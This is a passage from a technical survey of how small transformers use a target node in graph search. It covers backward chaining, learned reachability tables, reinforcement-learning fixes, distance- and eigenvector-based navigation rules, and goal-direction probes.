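In an appendix, Saparov and colleagues asked whether the networks search forward from the start or backward from the target. Using 100 graphs with a lookahead of nine, they tallied which nodes copied from which, including only nodes on the path from the start to the target.

In the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, the node at position i on the path copied mostly from the node at i − 1 in layers 1 and 2, from i − 2 in layer 3, and from i − 4 in layer 4. These are the distances in the chain above. The researchers conclude that this network seems to search backward from the goal.

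The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was less consistent. Layers 1 and 4 copied information from nodes nearer the start to nodes nearer the target, but in layers 2 and 3 most copying went the other way. The researchers suggest that the direction may depend on the random seed and call for more experiments. The two networks also had different training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the seed.

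The copying pattern supports the "backward" part of "backward from the goal", because it shows that nodes collect their predecessors, but it doesn't support "from the goal". v5 collects its predecessors just as v9 does, even though v5 is not the target. A search from the goal would have to begin at the target, or at least treat it differently from other nodes, as the tree network does, and nothing in the copying pattern singles out the last node on the path.

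The small graph at the start of this section shows why the difference matters. Suppose every node has collected itself and the nodes that can reach it. Node 6 then holds {2, 3, 6, 8} and node 1 holds {1, 4, 8}. If the target is 6, the network looks in node 6's set for a child of 8 and finds 3. If the target is 1, it looks in node 1's set and finds 4. The target only determines which set the network looks in, not what the sets contain. With forward sets, the network instead looks for the child of 8 whose set contains the target.

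The appendix does not show whether the trained network works this way, because it omits every node off the path. The merging is independent of the target if those nodes merge their sets as much as the nodes on the path do, but the target must have guided it if only the nodes on the path merge. The reconstruction also discards operations that do not affect the answer, so it would omit sets that belong to other possible targets. However, besides merges, it keeps operations that copy specifically from nodes reachable from the start or the target, which is a hint that the target may play a part before the end.

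To help settle this, one could run the network twice, with the same graph and start node but different targets, and find the first layer where the vectors at the edge tokens differ in ways that affect the answer. A difference alone would not be enough, as the next construction shows.

### The target as a final query

Networks can compute reachability without a target. Those studied by Ye and colleagues receive only a graph, with no start or target, and output whether each pair of nodes is connected. They extend their range by combining sets of nodes, much as in path merging. The range can triple with each layer because the set around a node in an undirected graph extends in all directions. Two sets of radius r can overlap when their centres are 2r apart, and copying the other set adds a further r, for a total of 3r.

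Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, show exactly where a target could enter such a computation. In this November 2026 paper, with proofs checked in the Lean language, they construct a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers, without a causal mask, that searches a directed graph depth-first with a limited view ahead. At each step it moves to an unvisited child from which the target is at most 2^(k−3) steps away, if there is one. Otherwise it takes any unvisited child, or backs up. Counting the step to the child, its lookahead is

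L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

The layers divide the work as follows:

| Layer | Computation | Uses the target? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the two ends of each edge and copies the target to every position | Copies it |
| 2 | Collects the nodes one step away from each node, and scores the ordinary depth-first moves | No |
| 3 to k − 1 | Doubles the range of every set | No |
| k | Selects the children of the current node whose sets contain the target | Yes |

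With six layers, the first reads the edges, the next four extend the sets' reach to 1, 2, 4 and then 8 steps, and the last applies the target. This gives a lookahead of nine. The reach grows in the same progression as in the chain.

In the last layer, each node v receives the value

z(v) = F(v) + B·A(v) − 2B·m(v) − B.

A(v) is 1 if v is a child of the current node and 0 otherwise, m(v) counts how often the search has visited v, and B is at least as large as any value of F. If v is a child, F(v) is positive exactly when v's set contains the target. If v is an unvisited child, the B terms cancel and z(v) = F(v). For every other node, z(v) is zero or negative. The target appears only in F, where the current position uses it as an attention query over the finished sets.

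In this construction, every position holds a perfect copy of the target from layer 1 to the end, so a linear probe would decode it anywhere, including at every edge. But only the copy at the current position affects the output, and only in layer k, so successful decoding doesn't show that the network uses the copy being probed. Replacing the current position's copy just before the last layer would redirect the next move towards the new target if that target were in range, while replacing the copies at the edges would have no effect. As in the tree network, an experimenter would have to repeat the replacement at every step. By the definition used here, only the copy at the current position is a goal representation, although the others contain the same information.

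This network tests whether the target is within range of a child, but not how far away it is. For example, suppose the edges are u → v, u → g and v → g, the target is g, and v comes first in the fixed order. The network goes from u to v before reaching g, even though g is one step from u.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that these weights exist but do not show that training finds them. Their construction shows that a network could do nearly all its computation without using the target, which makes this reading of the network trained by Saparov and colleagues plausible but does not confirm it. The first four layers of the six-layer network match the progression, and the network could use the target in the remaining two.

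### Searches that the target only ends

Ma and Sojoudi prove a training result for a two-layer network in which the target plays an even smaller role. The first layer, which they fix in advance, copies information from the preceding token. In the second layer, one head favours unvisited children of the current node, and the other favours the node from which the search arrived. The first head's signal is stronger, so the network backtracks only when the current node has no unvisited children. Neither head compares anything with the target, so the network would write the same trace for any target until the search reaches it and generation stops.

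Every training graph has the same shape with shuffled labels, and the target is always a node with no edges, so the search never reaches it during training. The network still learns a search that generalises. In an experiment with 16-node graphs, the trained network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test states, which came from 300 random graphs.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that for a one-layer network to do this on dense graphs with N nodes, the product of its number of heads, width and numerical precision must grow at least as fast as N², because a single round of attention must bring the last position enough information to identify any edge. With two layers, N log N is enough.

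In June 2026, the group that had proved that transformers can learn to write out a backward search in trees published a result for searching a tree that the agent isn't shown. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts at the root of a tree in which every internal node has k children. It can move up to the parent or down to a numbered child. At each node it learns only the node's identity and whether it is an internal node, a wrong leaf or the goal. The agent gets no demonstrations, but it receives a reward for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

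Two attention heads are enough to implement the policy. One identifies the moves the agent has already tried at the current node and suppresses them. The other uses the node labels to make a move up more likely at a wrong leaf and less likely at an internal node. After training on trees of depth 1, the agent can back out of a wrong leaf but does not reliably leave an internal node after trying all its children, so its success rate at depth l falls as 1/k^(l−1). Further training on trees of depth 2 fixes this, and the policy then works on deeper trees.

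The goal can't guide this search because the agent has no information about the goal's location. In the constructed version of the network, the weights for the "goal" label are all zero, since the episode is over by the time the label appears. The goal still affects the weights during training, through the reward. When every branch is equally likely to contain the goal, all successful policies take equally long on average, so the order of exploration doesn't matter. When some branches are more likely to contain it and training discounts later rewards, the best policy tries the most likely branch first.

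This order of preference is fixed in the weights and is the same in every episode, wherever the goal is, although it could be mistaken for a sign that the agent represents a goal. Both depth-first searchers explore systematically, keep track of where they have been and back out of dead ends, but neither contains a state that one could edit to send it somewhere else.

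## The target as a row of a learned reachability table

Every network described so far reads a new maze or graph in each prompt. A network can also memorise one fixed graph in its weights, so the prompt only has to give a start and a target. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen et al., 2024) studies such networks and derives a formula for the next node in which the target is one of two terms.

Each training sequence gives the start, the target, a path between them and an end-of-line token. For the path a, b, c, the sequence before the end-of-line token is "a c a b c". No prompt lists the edges, so the network has to learn them from example paths. The target is always the second token, so every later position can attend to it under the causal mask. At test time, the network receives a start and a target that were never paired in training and generates the path between them.

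### Two tables and a sum

The idealised algorithm in *ALPINE* uses two tables. The adjacency matrix A has A[i, k] = 1 if an edge leads from node i to node k, and 0 otherwise. The reachability matrix R has R[t, k] = 1 if some path leads from k to t, so row t lists the nodes from which the target t is reachable. At the current node i, the algorithm picks any k for which both A[i, k] and R[t, k] are 1, moves there, and repeats until it reaches t. With correct tables, it always finds a path if one exists.

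Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can do this with an arbitrarily small error rate, if its vectors have two more dimensions than the graph has nodes. The head attends to the target and retrieves its row of R, and the feed-forward step retrieves the current node's row of A. The network multiplies each row by a large number c and adds the results. A node in both rows scores 2c, and every other node scores at most c + 1.

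To find out what training produces, they simplify the model further. They fix the attention on the target, replace the embedding and output matrices with identity matrices, drop the position embeddings and normalisation, and reduce the feed-forward step to a single matrix. The probability that the next node is k is then

P(k | i, t) = exp(W_M[i, k] + W_V[t, k]) / Σ_ℓ exp(W_M[i, ℓ] + W_V[t, ℓ]).

Here i is the current node, t is the target, and ℓ runs over all tokens. The feed-forward matrix W_M takes the place of A, and W_V, the matrix the head applies to the target, takes the place of R. The algorithm requires a node to be in both rows, but this formula only adds two scores.

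Let N(i, t, k) be the number of times that k follows i on a training path to t, and N(i, t) the number of times that i has any successor on such a path. The gradient of the loss for an entry in the target's row is

∂loss/∂W_V[t, k] = Σ_i N(i, t) · P(k | i, t) − Σ_i N(i, t, k).

If k never comes next on a training path to t, the second sum is zero and the gradient is always positive, so training keeps lowering the entry. If k does come next on some path to t, the gradient turns negative once the entry is low enough, which keeps the entry from falling indefinitely. If t is never a target, the entry doesn't change. The same holds for W_M, with edges in place of reachability.

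The network therefore learns *observed* adjacency and *observed* reachability. An edge counts as observed if a training path uses it, and k counts as observed to reach t if k appears after the start on a training path to t. The start doesn't count because the network never has to choose it as a step towards the target.

### Three training paths

Suppose the training data consist of the paths a–b–c, c–d–e and a–x. Together they cover every edge of this graph:

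```
a ──→ b ──→ c ──→ d ──→ e
│
└───→ x
```

To get from a to e, the network has to step to b. The table below gives each candidate one point for being in the current node's row and one for being in the target's row.

| Next node | Edge from a | On a training path to e | Observed total | Total with true reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
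| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With true reachability, b alone scores highest. With observed reachability, b and x tie because neither appeared on a path to e. The nodes d and e tie with them, although a has no edge to either. Real weights are not exactly zero or one, so one candidate will usually score slightly higher than the others, but the training data doesn't link e to b any more than to x.

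If the network happened to choose correctly at a, it would reach another tie at b, between c, d and e. The first step without a tie would be at c, where only d appears in both rows. If ties were broken at random, the network would write the correct path one time in twelve.

Adding the training path y–b–c–d–e, where y is a new node, would fix this. Node b would then enter the row for e and score highest as the next node from a. The network would be combining an edge from one path with reachability from another, for a pair that was not in the training data. The sum can join two pieces of training data like this, but not a longer chain of them.

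Wang and colleagues explain the failure by arguing that learning unobserved reachability would raise the training loss. That is true where the full tables allow a correct step that the training paths never take. In this example, however, the true tables fit the three paths as well as the observed ones do. Under either set of tables, the correct node scores 2 at every step of these paths and all others score at most 1, so the loss approaches zero as the weights grow. Gradient descent in the simplified model still moves away from the true tables, because it lowers the entry for b in e's row just as it lowers the entry for x.

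### What the trained networks store

The formula assumes that attention stays on the target. Wang and colleagues checked this in ordinary one-layer, one-head transformers with 120-dimensional vectors, trained on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. When predicting the next node, these networks put almost all their attention on the second token, which is the target. The pattern was clearest on the smaller graphs, where the networks were also most accurate.

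The researchers then recovered both tables from the weights. To get a node's row of the adjacency table, they passed its embedding through the feed-forward step and the output matrix. For its row of the reachability table, they did the same but applied the head's value matrix first. This method assumes that the feed-forward step acts on the two parts separately, which is only approximately true. The average cosine similarity between the step's real output and the sum of its outputs for the separate parts was 0.87 to 0.93.

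On the 100-node graph, the large entries in the recovered adjacency table matched the real edges. The match got worse when the graph had more nodes than the vectors had dimensions. In the reachability table, observed pairs had clearly higher weights than the rest. Pairs that were reachable but not observed had almost the same weights as unreachable pairs, as the theory predicts.

To measure the effect on accuracy, they sorted the test pairs by *degree*. A pair has degree 0 if the start appeared partway along a training path to the target, degree 1 if only a neighbour of the start did, and degree 2 if the start has a neighbour whose own pair with the target is degree 1. All other pairs have degree 3 or more, including a and e in the example. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, repeated the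 test on many random 100-node graphs without cycles:

| Degree | Correct paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% |
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 2 | 63.8% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% |

The 63.8% accuracy at degree 2 could come from guessing rather than learned transitivity. Zhong and colleagues included each possible edge with probability 0.1, so nodes early in the order have about ten outgoing edges. Several of these may lead to the target, so guessing among them would often give a correct answer. Adding layers and heads did not remove the drop in accuracy, since networks in *ALPINE* with six layers and six heads still had trouble with pairs of degree 2 and above.

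Wang and colleagues also tested the account on Blocksworld, a planning benchmark about rearranging stacked blocks. They treated the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks as nodes and the legal moves as edges. The network wrote the sequence of arrangements instead of the moves. After training on 80% of all pairs, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest. Its attention was again on the target, and the recovered adjacency table matched the real one almost perfectly.

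The reachability table had a gap for the 24 arrangements in which all four blocks form a single tower. The network gave these towers low weights as steps towards other arrangements, even though every arrangement is reachable from them. The only legal move from a tower is to take off the top block, so a path without repeats can start or end at a tower but never pass through one. The gap therefore does no harm here. But Blocksworld provides no test of the transitivity failure, because none of its test pairs had degree 2 or more.

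### Steering without searching

In the simplified model, the target affects the choice only through its row of W_V. If an experimenter replaced that row with another target's row at every step, the network would behave exactly as if the prompt had named the other target. The row therefore meets the definition of a goal representation, as long as the new target's row is good enough to produce a valid path. The attention patterns suggest that the trained networks work in nearly the same way, but Wang and colleagues read the tables from the weights and did not try this swap in a running network.

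When the network runs, it looks up two rows and adds them without searching, whether the target is two steps away or ten. By contrast, the tree network studied by Brinkmann and colleagues climbs one edge per layer, and networks that read a new graph have to compute reachability from the prompt. This network already learned reachability during training, so the target only selects a row. A long correct path therefore doesn't prove that a network searched for it.

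This complicates the retargeting test. If an experimenter starts the network at a with target x and swaps in the row for e, the network will probably write an invalid path because e's row lacks b. It will then fail the test even though the swap worked. A fair test would compare the result with what the same network writes when the prompt names e. If the two match, the experimenter has changed the target successfully, and the remaining errors come from the table.

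Such a network would be an awkward case for Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search. One can replace its target, but it has no general-purpose search that would work for a target whose row is mostly empty.

### Filling in the table with reinforcement learning

A year later, largely the same group asked whether reinforcement learning does better. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two methods on the same task. Both let the network write its own paths and reward it for good ones, but only one comes with a proof that the network learns true reachability.

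The first method, *policy gradient*, raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 for any other, the loss is the same as in ordinary training on the correct paths the network has just generated. The benefit comes from exploration. In the example, a network asked for a path from a to e would occasionally generate a–b–c–d–e, and training on that path would put b and c into e's row. The network learns nothing about this pair until it generates a correct path by chance.

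Policy gradient improved accuracy on new pairs in these experiments, whereas further training on the original paths reduced it. But the network's paths became less varied until it wrote only one for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall.

The second method, *Q-learning*, trains the score of each step to equal the reward for that step plus the best score available at the next node. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for any step that doesn't follow an edge. They prove that the score for moving from i to k with target t then converges to

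A[i, k] + R[t, k] − 1,

where both tables are the true ones. A step along an edge towards the target scores 1. A step that meets only one of the two conditions scores 0, and a step that meets neither scores −1.

In the example, the step from d to e earns the reward and its score approaches 1. The step from c to d then takes on that score, followed by the step from b to c and then the step from a to b. The step from a to x stays at 0, so the network breaks the tie correctly. Information about the target spreads backward one edge at a time, much like backward chaining, but this happens over many training updates, and the finished network only looks up the scores. Unlike policy gradient, Q-learning doesn't need the network to write a complete path from a to e first, because each step can learn from the score of the next.

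In theory, this method repairs the transitivity failure, but the conditions are demanding. The proof requires the network to keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node, including illegal steps, which makes a million combinations in a graph of 100 nodes. The reward must also check every step against the real edges. When the researchers rewarded only complete correct paths, the scores for all steps short of the target converged to a single value, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

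The experiments support the theory but don't test this point directly. Q-learning with step-by-step rewards was clearly more accurate on new pairs than policy gradient, and the network's attention to the target rose above 95%. But the paper doesn't break down these accuracies by degree, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from pairs that require transitivity.

The original failure comes from next-token training on a fixed set of paths, although Wang and colleagues call it "a fundamental limitation of current Transformer architectures" in the abstract of *ALPINE*. Their own construction shows that one layer and one head can hold the complete tables, and the later theory gives a way to train the same architecture towards them.

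Changing the prediction task also helps, but less. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to predict the next two nodes at once, using an extra component that learns which node follows which. If k leads to a node already in the target's row, an error in the second prediction can raise the entry for k as well. In a simplified version where this component held the true edges, the average weight was 0.63 for observed pairs, 0.34 for the additional pairs that are learnable according to the theory, and about zero for all others. With a more elaborate version, the network extended its rows but did not complete them, and accuracy rose to 72.6% at degree 2 and 43.8% at degree 3 or more.

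### When the embeddings hold the graph

The simplified model in *ALPINE* treats each entry of the tables as a separate number, so learning about one pair of nodes reveals little about another. Real networks learn embeddings, which can place related nodes close together. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues found a case in which such embeddings solve a problem that a plain table of edges makes very hard (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025).

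In one experiment, transformers memorised a single large star graph, made of chains that extend from a root. The prompt names the leaf at the end of one chain, and the network has to output the first node on the path from the root to that leaf. The network memorised the edges as separate examples, in both directions, and practised finding the first node for 75% of the leaves. For the remaining leaves, it chose the right first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, even though no training example had shown it more than one edge of their chains.

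A chain's leaf and first node had more similar embeddings than nodes from different chains did. The networks could therefore pick the neighbour of the root whose embedding was most similar to the target's, without tracing the chain between them. The same structure formed when the researchers trained the networks only on edges. When they froze the embeddings so that this structure could not form, the networks failed at the task.

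The example graph is a small, lopsided star rooted at a. Embeddings of this kind would place e closer to b than to x and break the tie correctly. But the networks in *ALPINE* also had learned embeddings, and their weights contained almost no information about unobserved reachability.

Two differences may account for this. First, the networks in *ALPINE* saw edges only in the forward direction, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that reversed edges were important on their large stars. Second, in a star, the node closest to the target is also on the way to it, while in a dense directed graph two nodes can be close even though neither can reach the other. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* also presents the connections as separate training examples, and its models' success on large grids is further evidence that the transitivity failure depends on the graph.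 Adding only reversed edges to the training data from *ALPINE* would show how much their absence matters.

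## Choosing the next node by its distance to the target

A reachability table records which nodes lead to the target, but not how far away they are. With a measure of distance, a network could move to whichever neighbour is closest to the target, and repeat until it arrives. Two studies have found evidence of rules like this in small transformers, one using distances between the nodes of a graph the network has memorised, and the other using distances between the edges of a graph given in the prompt.

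### Adding two embeddings

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained networks on a single directed acyclic graph of 200 nodes. Each sequence lists the goal, then the start, then the rest of a path from the start to the goal. The graph never appears in the prompt. The training data contain every edge as a one-step path, along with longer paths between a sample of connected pairs of nodes. Any valid path counts as correct, however long.

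To find out how such a network picks the next node, the researchers reduced it to one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward step. Its attention concentrated on the goal and the current node, so they tried a rule that uses only those two:

v = v_goal + v_current

next node = the k with the largest e_k · v

Here v_goal and v_current are the vectors that the head's value matrix produces for the goal and current nodes, and e_k is the token embedding of candidate k. The inner product e_k · v equals e_k · v_current plus e_k · v_goal. This is the same sum of two scores as in the table-based rule, except that each score is now the inner product of two short vectors.

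The following embeddings are made up, and have two dimensions to keep the arithmetic visible. The path is at S:

```
      ┌──→ B ──→ D ──→ G
  S ──┤
      └──→ C ──→ E ──→ H
```

Let v_S = (3, 0), v_G = (0, 1) and v_H = (0, −1).

| Candidate k | e_k | e_k · v_S | e_k · v_G | Total, goal G | Total, goal H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (2, 1) | 6 | 1 | **7** | 5 |
| C | (2, −1) | 6 | −1 | 5 | **7** |
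| D | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| E | (0, −2) | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| G | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| H | (0, −3) | 0 | −3 | −3 | 3 |

If the model used only the goal's score, it would choose G next, even though S has no edge to G. The current node's score prevents this by favouring B and C, and the goal's score then determines which of the two the model chooses.

Khona and colleagues had expected something similar from Bayes' theorem:

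log P(next | current, goal) = log P(goal | next, current) + log P(next, current) − log P(goal, current)

The last term is the same for every candidate. The middle term rules out nodes that don't follow the current one. The first term favours nodes likely to lead to the goal, and the researchers assumed this likelihood falls with distance from the goal. The order in which their networks learned fits a split into two parts. The networks first stopped writing edges that don't exist, and began to get better at reaching the goal only from about the 200th training step.

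### Does the rule use distance?

The rule found a valid path for 99.8% of 500 start and goal pairs that were not in the training data, and the one-layer network found one for 99.6%, a difference of one pair. On 2,000 such pairs, the rule and the network produced identical paths more than 75% of the time.

The rule uses the trained network's own weights, so it is closer to a simplified copy of the network than to a separate model of it. It leaves out the exact attention weights, all other tokens, and the current node's own embedding, which stays in the network's residual stream. Leaving these out changes up to a quarter of the paths, so they affect which route the network takes, but they rarely affect whether it reaches the target.

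The accuracy is not evidence of distance, however, because a correct reachability table would also give a perfect score.

The evidence for distance is that e_k · v_goal tends to be lower for nodes with a longer average path to the goal. Khona and colleagues fitted a line to this relationship and report a slope of −0.106 per step. Unlike a correlation coefficient, the slope depends on the scale of the embeddings and doesn't show how closely the points follow the line. The relationship may also have a simpler cause. Nodes near the goal lie on training paths from more starting points, so training could raise their scores just because they appear more often.

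The network's preference for short routes is better evidence. Its paths are shorter on average than the real paths between the same nodes, which a perfect predictor would not learn from the training data. Because the data include all paths between the sampled pairs, such a predictor would favour the neighbour with the most paths to the goal, which is usually not the neighbour nearest to it. For the same reason, the Bayesian argument's assumption about distance does not follow from the data. Other transformers may not share this preference, though. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a network trained on shortest paths of three to five steps that could write accurate paths of more than ten steps, and suggests that transformers may favour probable paths over the shortest.

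The embeddings are also small. Khona and colleagues found that the one-layer network needed only about 20 dimensions to handle all the held-out pairs in a 200-node graph, and that performance dropped abruptly below that. With 20 numbers per node instead of a row of 200, what the network learns about one node has to affect others. This may help explain why it handled new pairs better than the networks in *ALPINE*. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the main reason is training on single edges. They also point out that the test paths overlap with training paths, which may let the network combine pieces it has already seen.

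### Edges as points in space

Cohen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on shortest paths. Each prompt contains a new graph, so the networks cannot store its distances in their weights. The graphs are undirected and have 3 to 10 nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order, with a marker after each, and then gives the start and the target. The network with four heads per layer output a shortest path for 99.42% of test cases. One-layer networks could not learn the task.

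The researchers took the vector at each edge's marker after the first layer as that edge's embedding. The edges come before the target in the prompt, so under the causal mask these embeddings cannot depend on it. They found that the distances between embeddings resemble distances in the *line graph*. A line graph has one node for every edge of the original graph, and connects two of them if the original edges share a node. For a corridor of five nodes, it looks like this:

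```
Graph:        P ─── Q ─── R ─── S ─── T
Line graph:      PQ ─── QR ─── RS ─── ST
```

The *Laplacian* of a graph is the matrix L = D − A. D has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal, and A is the adjacency matrix. For the line graph above, L is:

| | PQ | QR | RS | ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| QR | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| RS | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| ST | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

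An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero, and its eigenvector gives every node the same number. The eigenvector for the next smallest eigenvalue, the *Fiedler vector*, changes as little as possible between neighbours without being constant. Using its entries as coordinates therefore tends to put connected nodes close together, and further eigenvectors add more coordinates.

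Cohen and colleagues use a normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry by the square roots of the two nodes' neighbour counts. For the corridor, its Fiedler vector gives PQ, QR, RS and ST the coordinates 0.58, 0.41, −0.41 and −0.58.

In the four-head network, the distances between edge embeddings had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances computed from four eigenvectors. Before comparing them, the researchers reduced the embeddings to their four main directions and averaged the distances over 100 versions of each graph with shuffled edges and new labels. They say the averaging is needed because an edge's embedding cannot reflect edges that come later in the list. But the network has to find the path from a single list, where its embeddings may match the eigenvectors less well.

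### Spectral Line Navigation

From the embeddings and the attention patterns, Cohen and colleagues derived an algorithm they call Spectral Line Navigation. It first computes coordinates for every edge from the line graph's Laplacian. Then, at each step:

1. it takes the edges at the current node and the edges at the target;
2. it measures the distance from each edge in one set to each edge in the other;
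3. it finds the closest pair and crosses the current node's edge in that pair.

In the corridor, suppose the path is at R and the target is T. The target's only edge, ST, is at −0.58. RS is 0.17 away from it and QR is 0.99 away, so the algorithm crosses RS to S. At S, the edge ST is at distance zero, so the algorithm crosses it to T.

The algorithm found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, close to the network's 99.42%. This is much weaker evidence than the similar match in the study by Khona and colleagues. Spectral Line Navigation runs without the network, using exact eigenvectors, and any other good shortest-path algorithm would also match the network's accuracy. The researchers also adjusted the number of eigenvectors to each graph. One was enough for about 80% of graphs, and for the others they raised the number until the algorithm found the shortest path. This requires a correct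 answer to check against, which the network doesn't have. Comparing individual paths, especially where the algorithm goes wrong, would be more informative than comparing overall accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues argue that they can interpret the network's algorithm completely, but their account doesn't explain how the network computes the coordinates. Only one round of attention comes before the edge embeddings, and the tokens it reads still hold one node each. The account also doesn't explain how the network compares pairs. The second-layer heads that read the current node's edges and the target's edges each return a weighted sum, so the network would have to separate the edges again to find the closest pair.

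The training curves favour a single mechanism based on distance. The network first learned paths between directly connected nodes, then improved on all longer paths at the same time. If it had been learning a search that gradually extended its range, it would more likely have learned shorter paths before longer ones.

The researchers also predicted that the network would need at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges, which is up to 45 here. Networks of width 64 and above learned the task, while a network of width 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. But a network could need more dimensions for larger graphs under almost any algorithm. It is also unclear why this algorithm would need a dimension per edge when a single eigenvector is enough for most graphs.

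### Two kinds of distance

| | Khona and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | one, memorised in training | a new one in each prompt |
| What has a position | nodes | edges |
| Measure of closeness | inner product with the goal's vector | straight-line distance between embeddings |
| What it tracks | average path length to the goal | eigenvectors of the line graph's Laplacian |
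| Accuracy of rule and network | 99.8% and 99.6% | 99.32% and 99.42% |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the choice between nodes and edges may come from how each study presents its graph. The two notions might be related, because Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found Laplacian eigenvectors in the node embeddings of memorised graphs. They trained a minimal network, with only an embedding layer, on the edges of small graphs. The embeddings converged to the first few informative eigenvectors, although the training did not require distances and the network could have used many more dimensions. Transformers developed a similar but less tidy arrangement. It is not known whether this also happens in the directed graph that Khona and colleagues used.

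### Removing the signal that points to the target

The evidence for these rules comes from attention patterns, matching accuracy, and the relationship between embeddings and distance. Neither study changed activations in a trained network, and the test of network width involved training new networks.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *World Modeling in Transformers*, which studies a larger model, a 48-layer transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan. Given an origin, a destination and the moves so far, the model outputs the next move. They found that a two-dimensional plane in the residual stream, which they call a *goal compass*, encodes the direction of the destination. When they set this compass to a chosen direction at every move, the model moved in that direction, with a median error of 18.1° over routes of up to 12 moves.

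When they also removed the compass plane, the success rate on the longest trips, with the destination 18 to 32 moves away, fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane of the same size left the success rate unchanged. Without the compass plane, 99.5% of the moves were still legal. The network therefore uses separate signals to stay on the streets and to approach the destination, much like the two terms in the rule of Khona and colleagues.

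However, the compass encodes a straight-line direction, not a distance along the streets. This works in Manhattan because there is usually a street that leads roughly the right way. The taxi also wanders, like the routes in its training data. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, its successful rides were 3.7 times as long as the shortest route. This wandering may help it get around obstacles that would stop a taxi heading strictly for its destination.

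### Looking like planning

*Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) uses an explicit version of the same idea. For each legal action, a transformer estimates how many steps would remain afterwards, and the algorithm takes the action with the lowest estimate. It looks only one action ahead, but its plans can still be long and correct if the estimates are good.

Such a rule always arrives if every position except the target has a neighbour that is closer to the target. Each step then reduces the distance, so the path can't go round in circles or get stuck. Distance along open connections always has this property. Distance on the grid, ignoring walls, often doesn't. In the nine-cell maze from the start, take a path from (2,0) to (2,2):

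```
(0,0)──(0,1)──(0,2)
         │      │
(1,0)──(1,1)  (1,2)
  │             │
(2,0)──(2,1)  (2,2)
```

| Next cell | Steps to (2,2) along open connections | Steps to (2,2) ignoring walls |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 5 | 3 |
| (2,1) | 7 | 1 |

When distance is measured along open connections, the rule goes up to (1,0) and continues around the top of the maze. At (1,1) it moves farther from the target in grid distance to get past the wall. The network only has to compare two or three numbers at each cell to produce this planned-looking path, because the search already happened when the distances were computed, just as training had already filled in the reachability table.

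With grid distances, the rule selects (2,1), which is next to the target but separated from it by a wall. That cell is a dead end, so the path returns to (2,0) and keeps alternating between the two cells forever. (A network that doesn't enforce walls could step through the wall, as the early maze transformers sometimes did.) The rule can fail wherever a wall separates two nearby cells and the way around is long. Fixed embeddings of the cells cannot prevent this, because they are the same in every maze.

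Coordinates work best on graphs without such walls. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* defines a grid graph as one whose nodes have coordinates such that a path leads from u to v exactly when each coordinate of v is at least as large as the corresponding coordinate of u. Comparing coordinates is therefore enough to tell whether v can be reached from u.

Eigenvectors can take walls into account, since they depend on the connections between nodes. *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem* (Steinerberger, 2020) uses a function that is zero at the target and otherwise varies as little as possible between neighbours. Steinerberger proved that every node except the target has a neighbour with a lower value, so always stepping to the lowest neighbour reaches the target. In a tree, and so in any maze without loops, this path is also the shortest. But each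 new target requires a new function.

Spectral Line Navigation computes one set of coordinates for all targets, and it loses this guarantee. In a seven-node version of the corridor above, the normalised Fiedler vector places the six edges at 0.45, 0.51, 0.20, −0.20, −0.51 and −0.45. From the second node, with the target at the far end, the edge back to the first node is 0.89 away from the target's edge, while the edge forward is 0.96 away. Using only that eigenvector, the algorithm would step into the dead end, even though the maze has no forks. The plain Laplacian avoids this particular error because its coordinates fall steadily along a corridor.

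In graphs with loops, even Steinerberger's method can take a longer route than necessary. In one map, it took 22 steps where 17 were enough, although the average excess over all pairs of nodes was only 0.08 steps. In *Remarks on the Spectral Approach to Finding Short Paths*, Yancey and Yancey (2020) later constructed graphs in which the two endpoints stay within a fixed distance of each other while the method's path grows without limit.

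## When the target is in the prompt but the model does not use it

The networks that choose by a table or by distance use the target at every step. A network can also be given the target in its prompt and write a legal path, yet choose its route no better than chance. The clearest case is the star graph, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed so that each path contains a single decision.

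### One decision per path

In a star graph, several arms of equal length leave a centre, and the target is the end of one arm. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, then gives the centre and the target. The network has to write the path between them. This star has five arms:

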